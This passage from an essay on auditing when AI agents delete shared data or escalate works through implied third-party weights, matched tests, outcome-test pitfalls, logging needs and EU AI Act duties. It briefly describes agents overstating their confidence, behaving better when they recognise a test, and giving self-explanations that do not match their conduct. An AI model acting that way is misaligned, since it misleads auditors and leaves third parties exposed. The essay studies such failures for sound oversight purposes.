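An agent that needed 95% confidence to delete the user's folder but only 90% to delete the stranger's would have a w of 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. The scenario would have to make clear that the user loses nothing when the stranger's folder disappears. Otherwise an agent that cared only about its user's embarrassment would seem to care about the stranger.

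## Auditing the thresholds that operators set

An operator that chooses its agent's threshold decides how much risk other people bear, and it often gains by choosing a low one. Suppose the agent in the storage example finds 10,000 folders and is 97% sure that each is abandoned. If it asks about all of them, the operator loses 10,000 units. If it deletes them all, it destroys 300 folders that other teams need. If every team traced its loss to the agent, the operator would lose 50 units per folder, or 15,000 in total, and would prefer that the agent ask. If only one team in five does so, the operator loses 3,000, which is 7,000 less than it would lose by asking. The other teams lose 120,000 whether or not they find out that the agent was responsible.

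The operator's users have no reason to complain, because they would lose 20,000 units to the questions and at most 6,000 to the mistakes. The operator also has a reason to advertise more caution than it delivers, because customers can't check its promises against the threshold it set.

### Declared, configured and followed thresholds

An operator's "threshold" can mean the one it declares to the public, the one it configures in its software, or the one its agent actually follows. Suppose the operator's website promises that the agent asks before deleting unless it is 99% sure, but the operator has set the figure to 97%, and the agent overstates its confidence by two percentage points. *Act or Escalate?* shows that a constant bias of this kind lowers the effective threshold by the same amount, so this agent starts deleting when its true chance of being right is only 95%. The expected loss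 from a deletion, counting everyone's losses, is 4.7 units at the declared threshold and 23.5 at the one the agent follows.

The operator's false statement accounts for the gap between 99% and 97%. The remaining gap, from 97% to 95%, comes from a calibration fault that the operator may not know about, and the remedy is better testing.

Many operators never set a numerical threshold. They write something like "check with the user before doing anything risky" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. An auditor then has to infer the threshold from what the agent does. Apparently unrelated wording can matter too. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), a study of how agents compromise with partners, found that a simple persona systematically shifted the agents' risk taking. An auditor should therefore test the whole configuration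 that customers use, including any instruction to be "bold and proactive".

The public has little evidence on any of these gaps. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan notes that the safety report on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex covers destructive actions but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for clarification or approval when it should. The test prompts OpenAI released for its Model Spec covered only text conversations, and the company measured behaviour in agentic settings internally.

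Outsiders have audited models against developers' published specifications. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had one model write test prompts for each statement in a developer's specification, collected the tested model's responses, and had the developer's own model judge them. Across 16 models from six developers, they found inconsistencies of up to 20%. But no published audit appears to have compared the threshold an operator declares with the one it configures and the one the agent actually applies. The methods below are therefore proposals, most of them adapted from tools that researchers built to study police searches and economic forecasts.

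### The third-party weight that a threshold implies

Earlier, the third-party weight, w, went into the calculation and a threshold came out. An auditor can run the calculation backwards. Let t be the threshold the agent follows, c the principals' loss from a question, Lp their loss from a mistake, and Lt the third parties' loss from a mistake. At the threshold, acting and asking are equally bad:

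(1 − t)(Lp + wLt) = c

Solving for w gives:

w = (c/(1 − t) − Lp)/Lt

If the agent in the storage example starts deleting at 97%, then w = (3/0.03 − 70)/400 = 0.075. The agent behaves as if the other team's loss of 400 units were a loss of 30.

| Threshold followed | Implied w | What the other team's 400 units count for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | −0.025 | −10 |
| 96% | 0.0125 | 5 |
| 97% | 0.075 | 30 |
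| 98% | 0.2 | 80 |
| 99% | 0.575 | 230 |
| 99.5% | 1.325 | 530 |

The 95% threshold is below even the 95.7% that the user and operator would want for themselves, so the negative weight more likely means that one of the figures is wrong, or that the agent is reckless with everyone, than that it wants to hurt the other team.

The table also shows how precisely an auditor has to measure the threshold. An estimate of 97%, give or take one point, is compatible with any weight from about 0.01 to 0.2. From that estimate, an auditor can tell that the agent discounts the other team heavily, but not by how much.

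### When the costs or the confidence are wrong

The estimate of w also depends on the losses the auditor assumes. With the threshold still at 97%, w is slightly negative if the principals lose 2 units per question instead of 3, and 0.16 if they lose 4. An error in the third parties' loss matters less than one might expect. If the folder is really worth 4,000 units to the other team, w falls to 0.0075, but the agent still acts as if that team's loss were 30 units. An auditor who doesn't know what the folder is worth can still report the 30 units.

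An operator can exploit this. If an auditor reports a weight of 0.075, the operator can reply that it counts strangers' losses in full and that its users hate questions. For that to be true, a question would have to impose a loss of 14.1 units, nearly five times the assumed figure. The auditor should settle the loss values, or a range for them, before anyone sees the agent's results.

Another possible defence is that asking doesn't help much. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for a junior agent that can hand its task to a more reliable senior one. When there is no work left to pay for, the junior should finish alone if its confidence is at least q − c/L, where q is the chance that the senior gets it right. With q at 99% and a threshold of 97%, the implied weight rises from 0.075 to 0.2. For a person who approves or rejects a deletion, the catch rate, r, has a similar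 effect. If users stop half of the agent's mistakes, the weight is 0.325, and if they stop 21%, it is about 1. So a threshold that looks callous could come from an operator that cares about strangers and knows that its users don't read prompts. (That operator should still have moved the folder to the trash.)

Miscalibration is harder to handle. Suppose an operator sets a threshold of 99%, which implies a weight of 0.575, and the agent overstates its confidence by two points on other teams' folders. The agent then deletes folders when it has only a 97% chance of being right. An auditor who uses the agent's stated confidence calculates a weight of 0.575, and one who uses its true accuracy calculates 0.075. Both calculations are correct, but the higher figure describes what the operator intended, while the lower one describes how much protection the other teams got.

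### A matched test of who bears the loss

An auditor can avoid most of these assumptions with the paired test proposed earlier, in which only the folder's owner changes. Then c and L cancel out, and w is the ratio of the risks the agent accepts with the two folders.

In both versions, a mistake might destroy the only copy of a month's work, which belongs to the user in one version and to another team in the other. The auditor would tell the agent how often such deletions are usually correct, vary that figure from perhaps 80% to 99.9%, and run each version many times. The agent should have real tools and a real task, because models that Pochampally tested asked less often when they did the work than when they judged a proposed action.

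Detecting a difference takes fairly few runs. If the agent asks about the user's folder 50% of the time and the stranger's 70% of the time at the same stated accuracy, about 93 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring the weight w is harder. Thresholds of 98% for the user's folder and 96% for the stranger's imply that w is 0.5, but if each threshold could be off by half a percentage point, w could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.71.

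Two more versions would help to explain the result. In one, the loss would fall on the operator, for example if the folder held the operator's billing records. If the agent guards those files much more closely than a customer's, the operator probably influenced that priority. In the other, the stranger would have no way to find out who deleted the folder. If the agent becomes less careful, it is responding to the risk of blame, since the harm is the same.

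A test that tells the agent who owns a folder may make the agent look more careful than it is. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that dealt with both their owners and other people, concludes that current agents have no explicit model of whom they serve, whom else their actions affect and what they owe each person. An agent might give strangers full weight when it knows about them, but never check who owns a folder. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with the owner's name only in the folder's properties, where the agent will see it only if it looks.

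Asking the agent what threshold it uses would be much quicker, but its answer would be weak evidence. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, agents' statements about who was responsible for a decision had little connection with how far they had compromised in making it.

### Why error rates mislead

A matched test shows what an agent does in invented cases, but an auditor needs logs to see what it does in real ones. The obvious check is to compare how often the agent wrongly deletes its user's folders with how often it wrongly deletes other people's.

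The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test for discrimination. If police searches of one group of drivers find contraband less often than searches of another, officers are presumably searching the first group on weaker evidence. The test can fail even when the data are perfect. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives an example in which officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying a weapon. Suppose the white drivers above that threshold all have a 75% chance and the black drivers above it all have a 50% chance. Searches will then find weapons on 75% of the white drivers searched and 50% of the black drivers searched. The outcome test would indicate discrimination against black drivers, although the officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

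Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The average outcome depends on all the cases beyond the threshold, and many of them may be nowhere near it. The same thing can happen with an agent:

| | Folders | The agent asks below | Confidence in the folders it deletes | Deleted wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | The user's | 95% | Half at 96%, half at 99% | 2.5% |
| Agent A | Other teams' | 95% | All at 96% | 4% |
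| Agent B | The user's | 98% | All at 98% | 2% |
| Agent B | Other teams' | 95% | One third at 95%, two thirds at 99.5% | 2% |

Agent A treats everyone alike, but its error rate is higher for other teams because their folders are harder to judge. Agent B has a double standard that its error rates do not show at all. An operator that published only these rates would look bad if it used agent A and good if it used agent B.

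Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a threshold test to deal with this. The test takes how often officers search each group and how often those searches succeed, and uses a statistical model of how risk varies within each group to estimate the threshold that would produce both rates. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) points out that two groups can have the same success rate but different thresholds.

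Simoiu and colleagues applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found evidence that officers discriminated against black and Hispanic drivers when deciding whom to search. In Raleigh, the ordinary outcome test had indicated discrimination against white drivers, and they think infra-marginality may have produced that result. They warn that their test can find discrimination where there is none if search policies vary within a police department. An auditor would face the same problem if an operator set a different threshold for each customer and pooled the logs.

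In one respect, agents should be easier to audit than police officers, who don't write down a probability before each search. If the log contains the agent's confidence, the auditor can examine the deletions just above the threshold without modeling the rest. But there may not be many of these, and to tell a 3% error rate from a 5% one with the same reliability as before, the auditor would need about 1,500 from the user's folders and another 1,500 from other people's.

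### Working back from choices to losses

Economists have a related method for forecasters. If a finance ministry keeps predicting larger deficits than occur, it may be bad at forecasting, or it may consider underestimating a deficit worse than overestimating it. *Estimation and testing of forecast rationality under flexible loss* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows how to find the loss function that would make a series of forecasts rational, without seeing the model behind them.

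Suppose the loss is proportional to the size of the error, but each unit of error is worse when the forecast is too low than when it is too high. A rational forecaster will then deliberately forecast too high most of the time. If their forecasts are too high in 80% of years, forecasting too low must be four times as bad for them per unit of error. Elliott and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of G7 budget deficits by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, and found that allowing for unequal losses can significantly change whether the forecasts pass tests of rationality.

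For an agent, the equivalent is to see how its threshold moves as the stakes change. Dividing the earlier equation by c and by 1 − t gives:

1/(1 − t) = (Lp + wLt)/c

Suppose the principals would lose 70 from any mistake. The agent's threshold is 97% when the other team would lose 400, and 99.19% when it would lose 4,000. Between the two cases, 1/(1 − threshold) rises from about 33 to about 123. The only values that fit both are c = 3 for the cost of a question and w = 0.075 for the weight on the other team's loss. The auditor no longer has to assume the cost of a question, so the operator can't use the easy excuse that the auditor assumed the wrong one.

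Now suppose the threshold is 97% in both cases. The other team's loss has grown tenfold but the agent's threshold hasn't changed, so its w is zero. The figure of 0.075 from a single threshold would then have been a coincidence. Many operators probably have agents like this, since one fixed threshold is easier to configure than one that varies with the harm. I expect that checking whether the threshold varies would be among the most useful parts of an audit, because it requires only a rough ranking of how much different folders matter.

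An auditor can still mistake overconfidence for a low weight, because an agent that overrates its knowledge of other teams' folders makes the same choices as one that gives them little weight. In a second paper, *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), Elliott and colleagues showed similarly that standard tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from one with slightly unequal losses. The auditor can tell overconfidence from a low weight by checking the agent's calibration on shared folders alone.

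### The records an auditor needs

Nobody can make these checks afterwards if the operator kept the wrong records. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish auditing, the work of reconstructing what happened from trustworthy evidence, from auditability, the property of a system that makes this work possible. For a threshold, the evidence would have to include:

- the action the agent considered, whether or not it went ahead, and any reversible alternative
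- its confidence at the time, and the threshold, prompt and model version then in use
- who owned the affected files, and whether the agent looked this up
- any question it asked, the answer, and how long the answer took
- what happened later, according to the owner as well as the user
- the operator's estimates of each party's losses, with the date it made them

Ordinary technical logs hold only some of the information needed to audit an operator's thresholds. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss many important failures, such as unclear delegation or nominal oversight. It proposes also recording when authority passes between people and the system, when a person checks the system's work, and who made the final decision.

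The file should also include the agent's explanation of its own conduct, treated only as a claim to test. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, proposes that ordinary software assemble the evidence from records that an AI auditor cannot change. The AI auditor would draft findings, and a person would check them against the records, not a summary. The survey also suggests planting known faults to see how many the auditor finds. For a storage agent, these could be wrong deletions added to a copy of the log.

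### What the logs leave out

The most serious omission is harm that nobody reports, which makes an operator look better the less able its victims are to complain. Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 shared folders at a true 97% accuracy, so 30 teams lose files they need, but only six trace the loss to the agent. The log then shows an error rate of 0.6%. An auditor who accepted that figure would put the threshold at 99.4% and the third-party weight at 1.075, and conclude that the agent weights harm to strangers slightly more than harm to its principals. The user's own folders would show nearly their full 3% error rate, because users notice when their files disappear.

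Logs also lack outcomes for actions the agent didn't take. A user may say "no, keep it" about a folder that nobody needed. Auditors can address both problems by picking a random sample of cases, whatever the agent did, and asking the owners directly. This takes time from people who had no part in the task, so the sample should be small and concentrate on cases near the threshold.

Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. Chan expects target behaviours to become harder to elicit as models grow more aware of their situation. An auditor could replay real cases from the log in a simulated workspace, first unchanged and then with a different owner. If the agent asks much more often in the unchanged cases than it did originally, the replay isn't measuring its normal behaviour.

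Finally, the operator controls most of the evidence. It could show the auditor a cautious configuration and sell a bolder one, or delete log entries that make it look bad. The operator may be able to alter records that the agent can't, so an outside party should hold a copy. Chan mentions hardware-signed attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the software it runs, as a way for outsiders to check that the prompt in use matches the published one. Attestation might slow the system down, and it wouldn't reveal harm that the operator never heard about.

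### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains rules on logs and human oversight, but they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

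According to the European Commission's website, *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can trace how they worked. *Article 26*, on the same site, requires deployers (the organisations that use such systems) to monitor them, assign competent people to oversee them, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers (which develop systems and put them on the market) must also keep the logs they control for six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. An operator can be a provider, a deployer or both.

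Under *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But these articles don't require an operator to measure how many mistakes its overseers catch, declare a threshold, or record the agent's confidence and who would bear the loss. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and leaves the design to companies. Six months of logs may also be too little. An agent making 100 borderline deletions of shared folders a month would leave 600 to examine, far short of 1,500.

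Many agents will fall outside these rules altogether, since *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Act has no separate category for them. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, such as hiring or critical infrastructure, so an agent that tidies a company's storage is unlikely to qualify on that basis. It might still qualify if it is a general-purpose system. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat such systems as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. Agents outside the high-risk group still have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI (*AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026), but none of those duties covers when an agent should ask.

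Under the amended Act, the Commission's AI Office could carry out a serious audit. It may order companies within its remit to give access to their systems, explain them and retain data, and it may appoint independent auditors. Companies that supply misleading information face fines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says this remit covers systems built on general-purpose models when the same company, or group of companies, develops both. It would not cover a firm that builds an agent on somebody else's model.

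### Specifications from developers and operators

An auditor also needs a declared threshold to compare with the agent's behaviour. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must describe how they intend their models to behave, including how a model should rank a user's instructions against the system prompt. On 9 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published non-binding guidance by Kembery and colleagues on writing and implementing model specifications. It includes a taxonomy of specifications, eight open problems, and recommendations for companies, governments and researchers.

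A developer's specification can't set one threshold for every company that deploys its model, because a hospital's records and a student's downloads need different thresholds. Chan suggests that deployers might publish "downstream specs". For the storage agent, this could be one page listing the threshold for each kind of folder, the losses the operator assumed, and the measured error rate near each threshold.

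Chan also sees a risk that companies will make their specifications vaguer if they are under pressure to prove they follow them. An operator that promises only to "ask when appropriate" can never fail an audit. The penalty default for operators described earlier would remove that advantage.
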